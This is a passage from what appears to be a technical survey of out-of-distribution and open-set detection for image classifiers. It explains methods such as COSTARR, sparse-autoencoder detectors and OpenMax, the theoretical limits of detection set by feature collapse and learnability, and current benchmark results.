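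COSTARR therefore uses the features both before and after weighting. Let F be the feature vector and Hⱼ the same vector after multiplying each feature by its weight for class j. The detector joins the two into one long vector, Cⱼ = (F, Hⱼ), and stores the average μⱼ of this vector over the correctly classified training images of each class. For an input whose predicted class is m, the score is

S = λ × ½(1 + cos(Cₘ, μₘ)).

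The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The factor λ is the highest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 using the range of logits seen in training.

Suppose that in the invented moth network, species A's average activations are 3 for the eyespot, 3 for the tail, 0 for the band and 0 for the fringe. Logits from 0 to 6 are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The network predicts A for all four inputs below, though the logits for A and B are tied in the last row.

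| Input | Activations | Highest logit | Similarity | COSTARR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A, clear | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unknown moth with A's markings and B's band | 3, 3, 3, 0 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Unknown moth with faint traces of A's markings | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Unknown moth with A's eyespot and B's band | 3, 0, 3, 0 | 3 | 0.79 | 0.39 |

The max-logit score can't separate the first two rows, while COSTARR gives the unknown moth a slightly lower score because of its band. In the third row, the similarity is perfect because the cosine ignores strength, so only the logit reflects the weak response. COSTARR therefore still treats a weak response as evidence that an input is unknown, but also checks the pattern. It can detect an unexpected feature only if the network has learned that feature for some other class.

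Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with one ImageNet class in Hiera-H, a large vision transformer. They compared 40 familiar images of the class with the NINCO photographs that the network most confidently assigned to it. The mean logit was 9% lower for the unknown images than for the familiar ones (8.14 versus 8.96), while the mean COSTARR score was 43% lower (0.369 versus 0.647). Averages for a single class don't show how much the two groups overlap, but COSTARR also separated familiar from unknown images better than the max-logit score in the full NINCO test. With Hiera-H, AUROC was 90.7% for COSTARR, 78.6% for the max-logit score, and 87.2% for PostMax, an earlier method that divides the highest logit by the feature norm.

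The reason for COSTARR's gain is less clear than the gain itself. The team tested reduced versions of the method, using a measure that credits a familiar image only if the system accepts it and names it correctly. On NINCO with Hiera-H, the max-logit score got 0.706 on this measure and the full method got 0.812. A version that compared only the weighted features with their class average got 0.807, although it largely ignored the features that small weights suppress. In this network, most of the improvement seems to come from comparing a whole pattern instead of adding it up into one number.

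The suppressed features mattered more in ResNet-50, where the weighted features alone scored 0.365, the unweighted ones 0.681 and the full method 0.699. However, the reduced versions also chose the class by similarity, so the low score for weighted features may be partly due to choosing the wrong class.

### Sparse features across layers

COSTARR compares features from the end of the network, where one unit may respond to several unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second network designed to separate such patterns. It represents the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The common top-k version keeps the k largest feature activations for each input, sets the rest to zero, and learns to reconstruct the original activations from those k.

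Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues built a detector called SAID from these features in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). They trained one autoencoder on each of four layers of the vision transformer ViT-B/16, using only ImageNet photographs. Each autoencoder had 2,048 features. Those for the two earlier layers kept 128 features active, and those for the two later layers kept 384. The researchers then stored the average sparse vector for each class in each layer. For a new image, SAID computes the cosine between the image's sparse vector and the stored average for the predicted class in each layer, then takes the mean of the four results. A low mean counts as a sign of novelty.

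SAID responds when the expected features are absent, whatever other features are active. It can hardly detect a general lack of activity, because the autoencoder keeps a fixed number of features for every input, novel or familiar, and the cosine ignores how strong the activations are overall.

The table shows AUROC on ViT-B/16 for SAID and three of the seven methods that Karmacharya and colleagues compared it with.

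| Novel images | SAID | Mahalanobis | Max-logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (classes similar to ImageNet's) | 72.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% | 58.8% |
| NINCO | 87.3% | 86.4% | 72.4% | 66.0% |
| iNaturalist | 96.4% | 96.0% | 85.3% | 79.3% |
| Textures | 95.3% | 89.3% | 83.7% | 81.2% |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 92.9% | 92.3% | 81.6% | 76.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.6% | 93.8% | 58.4% | 52.7% |
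| Pictures of clothing | 98.2% | 93.4% | 84.2% | 79.6% |
| COVID-19 medical images | 98.1% | 92.6% | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Average | 92.4% | 89.4% | 75.3% | 70.8% |

With one network, the energy score was barely better than chance at separating handwritten digits from ImageNet photographs, though the two look nothing alike to a person. The same score reached 96.8% on the digits with ResNet-50, so the failure came from the combination of score and network.

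Comparing patterns clearly beats measuring the size of the output on this transformer. Its advantage is smaller over the Mahalanobis method, which also compares an input with class averages. SAID leads Mahalanobis by about 5 points or more on textures, digits, clothing and medical images, but by only about 1 point or less on the other four collections. A variant, relative Mahalanobis, corrects for how unusual an input is among all the training data. It matched SAID on SSB-Hard (72.6%) and nearly matched it on NINCO (87.2%).

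On ResNet-50, SAID averaged 89.6%, only 0.3 points above the next best method. It did worse than the max-logit score on SSB-Hard (64.3% compared with 72.5%). SSB-Hard may be difficult partly because of its labels. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite evidence that the ImageNet splits behind it overlap with the known classes by more than 40%, so a detector can be marked wrong for accepting a familiar object.

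### Why earlier layers help with some shifts

Adding earlier layers to the last one raised SAID's AUROC on every collection, but the most informative layer varied. The last layer worked best for NINCO and for ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects in unfamiliar styles. Earlier layers worked better for textures and for ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with corruptions such as noise.

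The training goal is a likely explanation. A classifier learns to give the same answer for a clean photograph and a slightly noisy one, so its later layers tend to discard the difference. Karmacharya and colleagues plotted each layer's sparse features and found that corrupted and clean images largely overlapped in the final layer. In the fourth and seventh layers, the corrupted images were easier to separate, and some even grouped by type of corruption. By contrast, an unknown animal photographed in good light has ordinary edges and colors, and it differs from the known classes mainly in how they combine.

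Earlier layers therefore help most with covariate shifts, which SAID's tests count as something to detect even when the object is familiar. Averaging scores across layers hides the difference between such a shift and a new object. An average score of 0.5 could come from 0.2 in early layers and 0.8 in late ones, which suggests a bad photograph, or from the reverse, which suggests an unfamiliar object. Keeping the layers separate would help whoever receives the input decide what to do, although a mismatch in a late layer can also result from an earlier one.

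Earlier layers can also help methods that don't use sparse autoencoders. A method that compares each input with its nearest stored training examples gained even more from earlier layers, though its AUROC remained below SAID's. Relative Mahalanobis sometimes got worse with them.

### How novel inputs activate class features

Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, trained a top-k autoencoder with 7,680 sparse features on the final summary vector of ViT-B/16. In all four collections of novel images they examined, the images activated the main features of the class the network assigned them to, but more weakly than familiar images do. For example, iNaturalist photographs that the network classified as plant pots activated the plant-pot features and barely activated the rosehip features. The consistently weaker activation supports a version of the first premise limited to the predicted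 class's features.

Their detector uses proportions instead of strength. It takes the 15% of features that are most active on average for the predicted class, rescales the input's activations and the class average so that each adds up to 1, and computes

Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ),

where P is the input's profile and Q is the class's. Suppose a class has three main features with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An input with shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 gets a novelty score of 0.27. An input with the right shares at half the usual strength gets zero, so it looks perfectly familiar. The detector reached an average AUROC of 87.3%, just below relative Mahalanobis at 87.6%. Replacing the formula with a cosine lowered it to 81.4%. In SAID, by contrast, the cosine worked best of the measures tried, so the right way to compare sparse patterns seems to depend on the layers and features in use.

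In *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) found medical images that a network labeled confidently even though almost none of the predicted class's sparse features were active. A clinical expert, who did not know which images were novel, picked them out as lacking the landmarks that the familiar images shared. Because the team had selected these cases for their low activations, the cases show that confident errors of this kind occur, but not how often.

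Their detector, CAPS, tests for the same mismatch indirectly. It adds a little of the predicted class's typical pattern to the activations and measures how much the class's logit changes. A familiar image already contains that pattern, so the logit should change less. CAPS had the highest AUROC in its comparison on retinal scans (93.7%) and tissue slides (95.3%). On endoscopy images it reached only 79.6%, below the Mahalanobis method's 84.1%. Chhetri and colleagues attribute the weak result to the small training set of 2,400 images, which probably gave the autoencoder too little data to learn distinctive class features.

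Shin and Kim (2026) report in *Don't Replace, Complement* that the finding about weak class features holds only for far-novel images, which mostly fail to activate the features typical of their predicted class. Near-novel images activate those features much as familiar images do.

### The predicted class and the dictionary

All these detectors compare an input's activations with the stored pattern for the class the classifier chose. If the network mistakes a familiar moth of species A for species B, the detector compares it with B's pattern and will probably report it as new. Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that this can be useful, because rejecting the moth at least prevents it from being given the wrong name. But the person who receives the rejected moth is wrongly told that it is new.

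Detectors that use sparse features also depend on the dictionary. Some features may never activate on any image, so their inactivity doesn't indicate that an image is new. Features that do activate vary even within a class. In Shin and Kim's autoencoder, which keeps 32 features per image, two ImageNet photographs of the same class typically share only about 5. A class average can be stable while individual members match it poorly, so one missing feature is weak evidence that an image is new.

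Training the autoencoder again may also produce a different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same language model with different random starting weights. In one case, only 30% of about 131,000 features were shared between runs, and top-k autoencoders were less consistent than an older type. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the unstable features, those that change between runs, still span similar regions of activation space each time, and that the stable ones carry most of the useful signal. If vision models behave the same way, retraining might change a detector's scores only a little but change its explanation of which feature was missing.

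### Small gains on near novelty

Shin and Kim use the dictionary only to choose directions, so their method, PLUS, doesn't rely on the exact set of active features. For each class, PLUS picks the 16 features with the highest average activation and uses their directions in the original activation space as axes. It then measures the Mahalanobis distance from the class average along those axes, using each class's own spread instead of the shared estimate that made a silent input look like a small gray moth. Because PLUS is meant to supplement other detectors, it rescales this distance to match another detector's score and adds half of the result to that score.

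This raised the near-novelty AUROC of 18 detectors on all seven networks tested. Choosing 16 dictionary features at random gave essentially no gain, so it matters that the features are the class's most active ones. The autoencoder matters less. Directions from principal component analysis, a standard way to find where data vary most, worked slightly better on ViT-B/16 (81.6% versus 81.2%) and worse on ResNet-50 (76.7% versus 78.2%).

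PLUS most improved the detectors that had been performing poorly. On ViT-B/16, it raised the energy score's AUROC on near novelty from 62.4% to 73.3%. It raised Mahalanobis++ only from 79.9% to 81.1% on near novelty, and lowered it from 93.3% to 92.3% on far novelty. On the same two near-novelty collections, SAID averages about 80%, Oh and colleagues' detector gets 79%, and Relative Mahalanobis, which needs no dictionary, gets about 80%.

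## Novelty that the learned features cannot register

The detectors described so far all depend on the second premise, that a novel input leaves some trace in the activations, but this can fail. In the invented network, the moth with all of species A's markings and a metallic patch has activations of 3, 3, 0 and 0, exactly like a clear photograph of A. COSTARR can't recover the patch because the network never learned that feature, although it can recover learned features that small class weights hide.

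### The limit and its proof

Let E(x) be the encoder's activations for input x, and let s be any score computed from those activations. If a familiar input x and a novel input y have E(x) = E(y), then s(E(x)) = s(E(y)), so any threshold on s accepts both or rejects both. This holds for every such score, including the max-logit score, distances and template matches.

Exact matches are rare in real networks. Overlap is more common, with some activations arising from both familiar and novel inputs in different proportions. Let P be the distribution of activations for familiar inputs and Q the distribution for novel ones. A detector amounts to a set R of activations that it rejects. Its false-alarm rate is P(R) and its miss rate is 1 − Q(R), so its balanced error, the average of the two, is

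½[P(R) + 1 − Q(R)] = ½[1 − (Q(R) − P(R))].

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest value of Q(R) − P(R) over all sets R. The balanced error is therefore at least (1 − TV)/2. If the distributions are identical, TV is 0 and no detector does better than chance. The bound also holds for a detector that decides partly at random, because its error is an average of the errors of fixed rules.

Encoding can't increase the total variation distance between P and Q. Under either distribution, any set of activations has the same probability as the set of all photographs that the encoder maps into it, so any difference between P and Q among the activations already existed among the photographs. But a difference among the photographs can disappear among the activations, because the encoder can map photographs from inside and outside a set to the same activations.

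Suppose an encoder responds to moths at one of three levels.

| Response | Familiar moths | Novel moths |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 70% | 30% |
| Moderate | 20% | 20% |
| Weak | 10% | 50% |

Rejecting the weak responses catches 50% of the novel moths and wrongly flags 10% of the familiar ones. This gap of 40 points is the largest that any set of rejected responses can give, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.4 and the lowest possible balanced error is 30%. Ranking weaker responses as more novel gives an AUROC of 74%.

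Now suppose that 90% of the novel moths have a metallic patch and no familiar moth does. A person who looks only for the patch misses 10% of the novel moths and raises no false alarms, for a balanced error of 5%. The total variation distance (TV) between the novel and familiar photographs is therefore at least 0.9, and this encoder has lost more than half of that distance.

The limit depends on which layer a detector reads. An earlier layer may still respond to the patch, and the bound is looser for a detector that reads that layer. The bound is also optimistic because it assumes the best set R, and finding that set requires knowing how novel inputs behave. A designer with only familiar data will usually do worse.

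### Why training discards the difference

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, which depends only on the logits. A feature for metallic patches lowers the loss only if patches help to separate the known species. If patches appear equally often on both species, responding to them adds variation that the network must cancel out, so training tends to suppress the feature rather than build it.

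Researchers call it feature collapse when a network gives novel and familiar inputs nearly the same activations. A related fault is excessive invariance, where a representation barely changes when the input changes in a way that matters. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, give excessive invariance as one of two reasons why detectors based on familiar features miss anomalies. The other is that the network may have no useful feature for whatever is new.

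Designers also build in invariance. Li and colleagues note that network architectures and the distortions applied to training images are meant to keep predictions stable when, for example, an object moves within the frame.

Li and colleagues demonstrated overlapping features most clearly with a ResNet-18 trained on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. The network classified these with 95% accuracy. Telling a cat from a truck doesn't require the features that tell a cat from a dog. When the researchers showed the network dogs, the dogs fell almost entirely on top of the cats in a two-dimensional plot of the activations. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

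That number alone doesn't prove the information was gone. Dietterich and Guyer's comparison on CIFAR-10 showed that the Mahalanobis method can do badly even when the features contain a usable signal. The plot makes collapse the more likely explanation here, although a two-dimensional plot can hide differences in the other dimensions. Training on extra classes helps because it trains the network to keep more such differences.

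### How far the kitten analogy holds

Dietterich and Guyer compared this limit to an experiment on cats. In a normal cat's visual cortex, each cell prefers lines of a certain orientation, and together the cells cover all orientations. For *Development of the Brain depends on the Visual Environment* (1970), Blakemore and Cooper raised kittens from two weeks to five months old among stripes that were all vertical or all horizontal. They reported that the cats became virtually blind to contours at right angles to those stripes. When someone shook a vertical rod, a cat raised with vertical stripes ran to play with it, while one raised with horizontal stripes ignored it. Turning the rod on its side reversed their reactions.

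Later studies support the effect but differ on its size. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* (Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill, 2013) describes conflicting early recordings. Some researchers found no cells that responded to the orientations a kitten had not seen, and others found no change at all. Most studies now find that the familiar orientation takes up more of the cortex, but one imaging experiment measured an increase of about 60% and others found a three- to sixfold difference. The studies restricted vision in different ways and used animals of different ages, and some early samples of cells may have been biased.

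The effect also depends on timing and can reverse. In *A Postnatal Critical Period for Orientation Plasticity in the Cat Visual Cortex*, Tanaka, Tani and colleagues (2009) fitted kittens with goggles that restricted their vision to one orientation. Wearing the goggles for two weeks from about four weeks of age left most of the cortex preferring that orientation. Starting at seven weeks had far less effect. In four kittens that began wearing the goggles between 29 and 39 days of age, three days of normal vision erased the change. The change lasted longer after four to six weeks of goggles, and persisted through three weeks of normal vision in the two kittens tested.

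There is less evidence about what such cats can actually see. The vision researcher Donald Mitchell recalls in *My 50 Year Odyssey to Develop Behavioral Methods* (2025) that behavioral tests were scarce during the dispute over the recordings. His team's early tests took so long that the cats were young adults by the end and might have partly recovered.

The experiments therefore support a weaker analogy than permanent blindness. Early experience shifts a visual system toward what it encounters, and normal vision can sometimes undo the shift. Kittens also have some of this structure before their eyes open, whereas a classifier starts with random weights and has no equivalent of three days of normal vision after training.

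### Distance and doubt as substitutes for novelty

Li and colleagues use feature overlap as part of a broader case against detectors built on classifiers. They object that logit scores measure uncertainty about which known label applies. Distance scores have a similar problem because they measure only how unusual the activations are. Neither kind of score measures whether the input came from a different source, and Li and colleagues argue that adjusting the scores cannot fix this.

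Researchers trained an "oracle" on the activations of four ImageNet networks to estimate how much error comes from missing information. The oracle was a linear classifier that learned from labeled examples of both familiar and novel images, which a real detector never has. It still couldn't fully separate familiar images from the harder collections of novel ones. On ImageNet-OOD, which shows objects outside the ImageNet classes, its AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect even with the largest version of DINOv2, a model pretrained on internet-scale data.

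Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong. A linear classifier can only weight the features and add them up, so a more flexible classifier might find differences that the linear one misses. The shortfall is therefore an estimate of the actual limit, (1 − TV)/2.

Much of the remaining error arose because a designer with only familiar images doesn't know which features will matter. When the team restricted the Mahalanobis method to the directions in feature space that best suited one novel collection, its AUROC on that collection rose by more than 10 points on average. But with one of the networks, the directions that worked for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist photographs. Detection can therefore fail even when the second premise is true.

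Logit scores failed on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so they have more than one correct label and leave the network unsure. With only these photographs as the familiar set, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was about 60%. The networks were as confident about unfamiliar pictures of striped textures as about familiar images, and detection was close to chance. Across 14 networks, logit scores had an average FPR95 of more than 60%.

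The paper reports similar failures in language. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, wrongly accepted over 90% of the examples from each of two other datasets. One of them, SNLI, has the same task and the same three labels. If the model answers those examples correctly, accepting them is arguably a failure only when the goal is to detect any change of source.

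Several popular remedies ran into trouble as well:

- **An extra class for anything else.** Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognized bottles and cans as novel but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
- **Outlier exposure.** Training a CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about example outliers improved detection on most collections of new classes. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes.
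- **Uncertainty about the weights.** Li and colleagues estimated how uncertain a network's last layer was about its own weights. More familiar data made the layer surer of its weights and made detection worse.

The last result depends on the model. A single layer on top of fixed features has little freedom left once the data have determined its weights. A model flexible enough to behave differently wherever it has no data could stay uncertain there, no matter how many familiar examples it is trained on.

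These scores come without a guarantee, but they can still be useful. Doubt and distance often correlate with novelty, which is how detectors exceed 90% on some collections. Li and colleagues instead want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different source, but by Bayes' rule, that probability depends on what the other source tends to produce. Someone who has only familiar data must assume what that is, and Li and colleagues themselves say that collecting representative examples of novelty is often unrealistic.

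### What the features leave unexplained

One way around the limit is to go back to the input and ask how much of it the features account for. Sivaprasad and Fritz do this with B-cos networks, a design in which each unit responds strongly only when its input points in nearly the same direction as its weights. For any single input x, the whole network reduces to one weighted sum, with weights θ(x) that serve as an explanation of the output. The novelty score is

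1 − cos(θ(x), x),

so it rises as more of the input falls outside the explanation.

Suppose, for simplicity, that an image consists of three values, for the eyespot, the tail and the metallic patch, and that the explanation for species A has weights of 1, 1 and 0. An ordinary A has values of 3, 3 and 0 and a novelty score of 0. The moth with the patch has values of 3, 3 and 3. The weighted sum is 6 for both moths, but the cosine falls from 1 to 0.82 for the second, so its novelty score is 0.18. The score can separate them because it uses the image as well as the network's response.

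The method only partly avoids the limit. Sivaprasad and Fritz compare the explanation with the image itself to detect defects such as scratches, but to detect a new kind of object, they compare it with the activations of a later layer. When the object closely resembles the familiar class, they use a layer just before the end of the network. Comparing at a later layer cannot reveal anything that earlier layers have discarded.

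They add this novelty score to a familiarity score, which is the distance to the two nearest training examples in feature space. In their tests, one class counts as normal and everything else as an anomaly. The combined method had the best or joint best AUROC on six of eight datasets. The paper reports an average lead of more than 2.5 points over the next best method, but its eight listed results average 94.6% for the new method and 93.9% for the strongest earlier one, a lead of 0.7 points. On photographs of manufacturing defects, the combined method reached 89.3%, well below the 99.1% of a method designed for such defects.

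The benefit is larger in some cases. One test paired each CIFAR-10 class with the CIFAR-100 class hardest to tell from it. Adding the novelty score raised performance from 0.78 to 0.91 for dogs paired with wolves, but left it at 0.83 for trucks paired with pickup trucks. On three datasets, Sivaprasad and Fritz also report about 40% fewer errors, most of them presumably missed anomalies. They chose the threshold for each class knowing the anomalies, so a designer with only familiar data shouldn't expect the same reduction.

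An unexplained part of an image may also be unimportant. A classifier can identify a moth without representing the leaf under it, so a common moth on an unusual leaf could leave as much of the image unexplained as a new species of moth on an ordinary leaf.

Reconstruction methods follow the same idea. A network learns to compress familiar images and rebuild them, and the difference between an image and its rebuilt copy serves as the novelty score. If the network rebuilds the moth without its metallic patch, the patch shows up in the difference. But a network that has learned to copy images in general will also rebuild the patch. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and their error in removing noise can serve as a similar score. Li and colleagues found that this error did not reveal novel images for a Diffusion Transformer, a modern diffusion model.

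### Why novel images can seem more likely

Many generative models estimate how likely an image is under the training distribution, but several teams have found since 2018 that such models can assign higher likelihoods to novel images than to familiar ones. A low likelihood is therefore not a reliable sign of novelty, although it seems to offer a more principled test.

One reason is that likelihood measures density at a point, and the densest point can be very unusual. Suppose an image has 100 independent features, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical image's squared distance from the center is about 100. An image with every feature at exactly 0 would be very unusual, but its density would be about e⁵⁰ times that of a typical image. A novelty score based on low likelihood would therefore rank it as the most familiar image.

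Likelihood also depends on how one records the image. Storing brightness on a logarithmic scale changes the density of some images more than others and can reverse which of two images is more likely. Li and colleagues point out that the ratio of an image's density under the novel source to its density under the familiar source doesn't depend on the scale. But calculating this ratio requires a model of the novel source.

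They illustrate the conflict with a one-dimensional example. Familiar values follow a bell curve centered on 0 and novel values follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the familiar data perfectly treats values far from 0 in either direction as novel, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model centered far to the left fits the familiar data badly but ranks higher values as more novel, and it reaches 92.1%. The worse model scores higher only because the novel values lie to the right. If they were centered on −2, the good model would still get 85.5%, but the bad one would get 7.9%.

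Real models showed a similar mismatch between fit and detection. Li and colleagues fitted bell curves to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then simplified the curves' shapes in steps. The fit got worse at each step, but detection improved. Among models of different sizes trained on photographs of faces, those that assigned higher likelihoods to faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

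### What familiar data can teach

The one-measurement example also shows why no algorithm can learn the best detector for every kind of novelty. The best ranking when novel values lie to the right is the exact reverse of the best ranking when they lie to the left. But the familiar data are the same in both cases, so an algorithm trained only on those data must produce the same ranking for both.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) turn this kind of reasoning into a general theory in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given only familiar examples, approaches the performance of the best available detector as the number of examples grows. The same rate of improvement must hold for every pairing of familiar and novel sources under consideration. They prove that OOD detection can't meet this standard for all data sources at once,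 whether they measure it by error or by AUROC, because familiar and novel data may overlap. Ordinary classification can meet a comparable standard for all data sources.

Even when familiar and novel inputs don't overlap, detection with fully connected networks is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because each pixel has a limited number of values. But there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10, so a guarantee that takes effect as the number of examples grows without limit is of little practical use.

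The theory is more favorable to detection when novel inputs can come from a narrower range of sources. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images when the novel images differ clearly from familiar ones in both subject and style. They also give conditions that support several established detectors, including the softmax baseline and the energy score. This partly answers Li and colleagues, since a score that measures the wrong thing can still work under the right conditions. Both groups agree that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

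Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtain more positive results by relaxing the standard from uniform to non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires one number of examples to be enough for every case covered, while non-uniform learnability lets that number vary from case to case. Several problems that are impossible to learn uniformly become learnable under this weaker standard. However, the number of examples needed may depend on facts about the novelty that the designer doesn't have.

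### Inferring a missing variable

An agent can also get evidence from observing the results of its actions. If two situations look identical to it but turn out differently, its description of them may have left something out. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) presents an agent that reasons this way.

Their running example is a barley farm. The agent knows about soil, rain, grain, fertilizer, yield and protein, but it has no concept of fungus. Suppose two harvests match on every variable it knows, yet one earns a reward of 1 and the other 0.5. In their model, the reward is a function of the farm's state alone, so the same state cannot give two different rewards. The agent can therefore conclude that it is missing at least one variable.

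Contradictory advice can reveal the same gap. If an expert recommends pesticide on one occasion and advises against it on another that looks the same, the agent infers that the occasions must have differed in some way.

The agent asks questions to find the missing variable, because the contradiction doesn't identify it. It might ask the expert what was different this time and learn that the temperature was high. Or it might ask what it cares about besides yield and protein, and learn that it cares about bad publicity. Each reply introduces at most one new term, because the number of possible causal structures grows extremely fast with the number of variables. In simulations on randomly generated problems, the agent converged on the best policy even though it was initially unaware of variables that the policy depended on.

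The inference assumes that rewards don't vary by chance. If they did, two identical harvests could give different rewards even when the agent's description was complete, and the agent would need many repetitions to tell chance from a missing variable. Innes and colleagues also assume that the expert knows the whole problem and always answers sincerely, and that the agent can observe a new variable as soon as it hears the name. A trained classifier doesn't meet the last assumption, since hearing about metallic patches doesn't give it a feature for them. The method also needs at least two outcomes to compare, so it can't detect a missing variable before the first bad harvest.

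## Open-set benchmarks and the choice of threshold

Even if the features reflect an input's novelty, a detector still needs a cut-off between familiar and novel. The third premise is that a designer can set that cut-off using only familiar data and still get tolerable numbers of misses and false alarms.

### Open space risk

In 2013, Walter Scheirer and colleagues formalized the goal of open-set recognition as keeping two risks low. One is the risk of misclassifying a familiar input. The other, which they called open space risk, is the risk of assigning a known class to an input far from anything in the training data. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, point out that this definition does not specify how to measure distance or in which space to measure it.

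Suppose a network has one feature, which familiar moths activate at values from 4 to 6, and any activation more than 1 unit outside that range counts as far from the training data. A rule that accepts every activation from 4 to 100 covers 96 units, 93 of which are far. A rule that accepts only activations from 3 to 7 has no open space risk, but it still accepts an unknown species with an activation of 5, because open space risk depends only on distance from the training data.

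A softmax classifier resembles the first rule, since its confidence can keep growing far from the training data.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult's OpenMax was the first method to adapt a deep network to open-set recognition. It replaces softmax with a version that has an extra class for unknown inputs. It sets that class's probability by comparing an image's whole vector of logits with a stored pattern for each class. A photograph of a hammerhead shark, for example, normally raises the logits for other sharks and for whales, but not for baseballs.

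OpenMax works in six steps:

1. For each class, average the logit vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, suggests this shape.
3. For a new image, take the ten classes with the highest logits. Use each class's Weibull curve to convert the image's distance from the class average into a probability that the image is an outlier.
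4. Remove a share of each of these logits. The share is the outlier probability times a weight that falls from 0.9 for the top class to 0 for the tenth.
5. Add up the removed amounts to get a logit for "unknown", and apply softmax to all the classes, including this one.
6. Reject the image if "unknown" is the most probable class or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

The paper's printed formula uses the complement of the outlier probability in step 4. This must be a misprint, since the complement would make distant images look familiar.

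Suppose the top class has a logit of 10 and the other logits are too small to matter. If the outlier probability is 0.8, step 4 moves 72% of the top logit to "unknown". The class is left with 2.8 and "unknown" has 7.2, so softmax assigns "unknown" a probability of 98.8%. If the outlier probability is 0.05, the class still has a logit of 9.55, and the probability of "unknown" is about 0.01%.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, with 50,000 familiar images, 15,000 from categories that ImageNet had dropped, and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images (4.3% of the test set) correctly than softmax with its best threshold. They also proved that a threshold on the "unknown" probability limits open space risk, as long as distance is measured between logit vectors. This guarantee doesn't help with an unknown species of shark whose logits closely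 match those of a known one.

Bendale and Boult wrote that no experiment can optimize a threshold over all the unknowns a system might encounter. They chose their settings using a sample of novel images, so even the first deep open-set method relied partly on unfamiliar data.

OpenMax has not kept its lead over the highest softmax probability. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares the two methods on two collections of near-novel images. Their average AUROCs were nearly equal (73.6% for OpenMax and 73.5% for softmax), but OpenMax wrongly accepted more of the novel images (88.8% versus 81.9%).

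### How the main benchmarks are built

The Semantic Shift Benchmark (Vaze and colleagues) takes its known and unknown classes from the same collection of birds, cars or aircraft. This controls for covariate shift, so a detector gets little help from differences in framing or image quality. The benchmark also sorts the unknown classes into easy and hard groups by their similarity to the known ones. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares several recent training methods on it. The best AUROC for birds was 83.2% on the easy group and 72.6% on the hard group. For cars, it was 91.0% on the easy group and 81.6% on the hard group.

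A larger version uses ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known classes and draws the unknown classes from the much bigger ImageNet-21k. SSB-hard is the difficult half of this version.

Every photograph in NINCO was inspected to avoid the overlap with known classes that affects SSB-hard. According to Rabinowitz and colleagues, the NINCO paper also reports objects from known classes in other popular test sets, including in 59.5% of Places images and 20% of Textures images.

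OpenOOD v1.5 makes results from different papers comparable. It fixes the data splits, with SSB-hard and NINCO as near novelty and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far novelty. It also supplies separate novel images for choosing a detector's settings.

Novel images from another source may differ from ImageNet images in more than their subject. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* by looking for novel images in ImageNet's own validation set. An earlier relabeling project had left 2,597 of the set's 50,000 images without a class. Two annotators examined each of these using a GPT-5.4 description, a reverse image search and pictures of similar classes, and a third joined when they disagreed.

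In 655 of the images, the object was identifiable but outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) that ImageNet had labeled an electric ray. Another 962 images showed an object from a known class, and 980 remained ambiguous. People had already mistaken the 655 novel images for familiar ones, so they form a deliberately hard test rather than a typical sample of novelty.

### Current scores

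On the standard tests, detectors now catch most far-novel images, but their results on near-novel images vary widely. The table shows this using FPR95, the share of novel images wrongly accepted. The Vendi novelty score comes from *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

| Network | Detector | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | *Mahalanobis++* | 46.9% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
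| Swin-T | Vendi novelty score | 70.0% | 41.9% | 15.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | SAID (Karmacharya and colleagues) | 83.8% | 47.8% | 15.2% |
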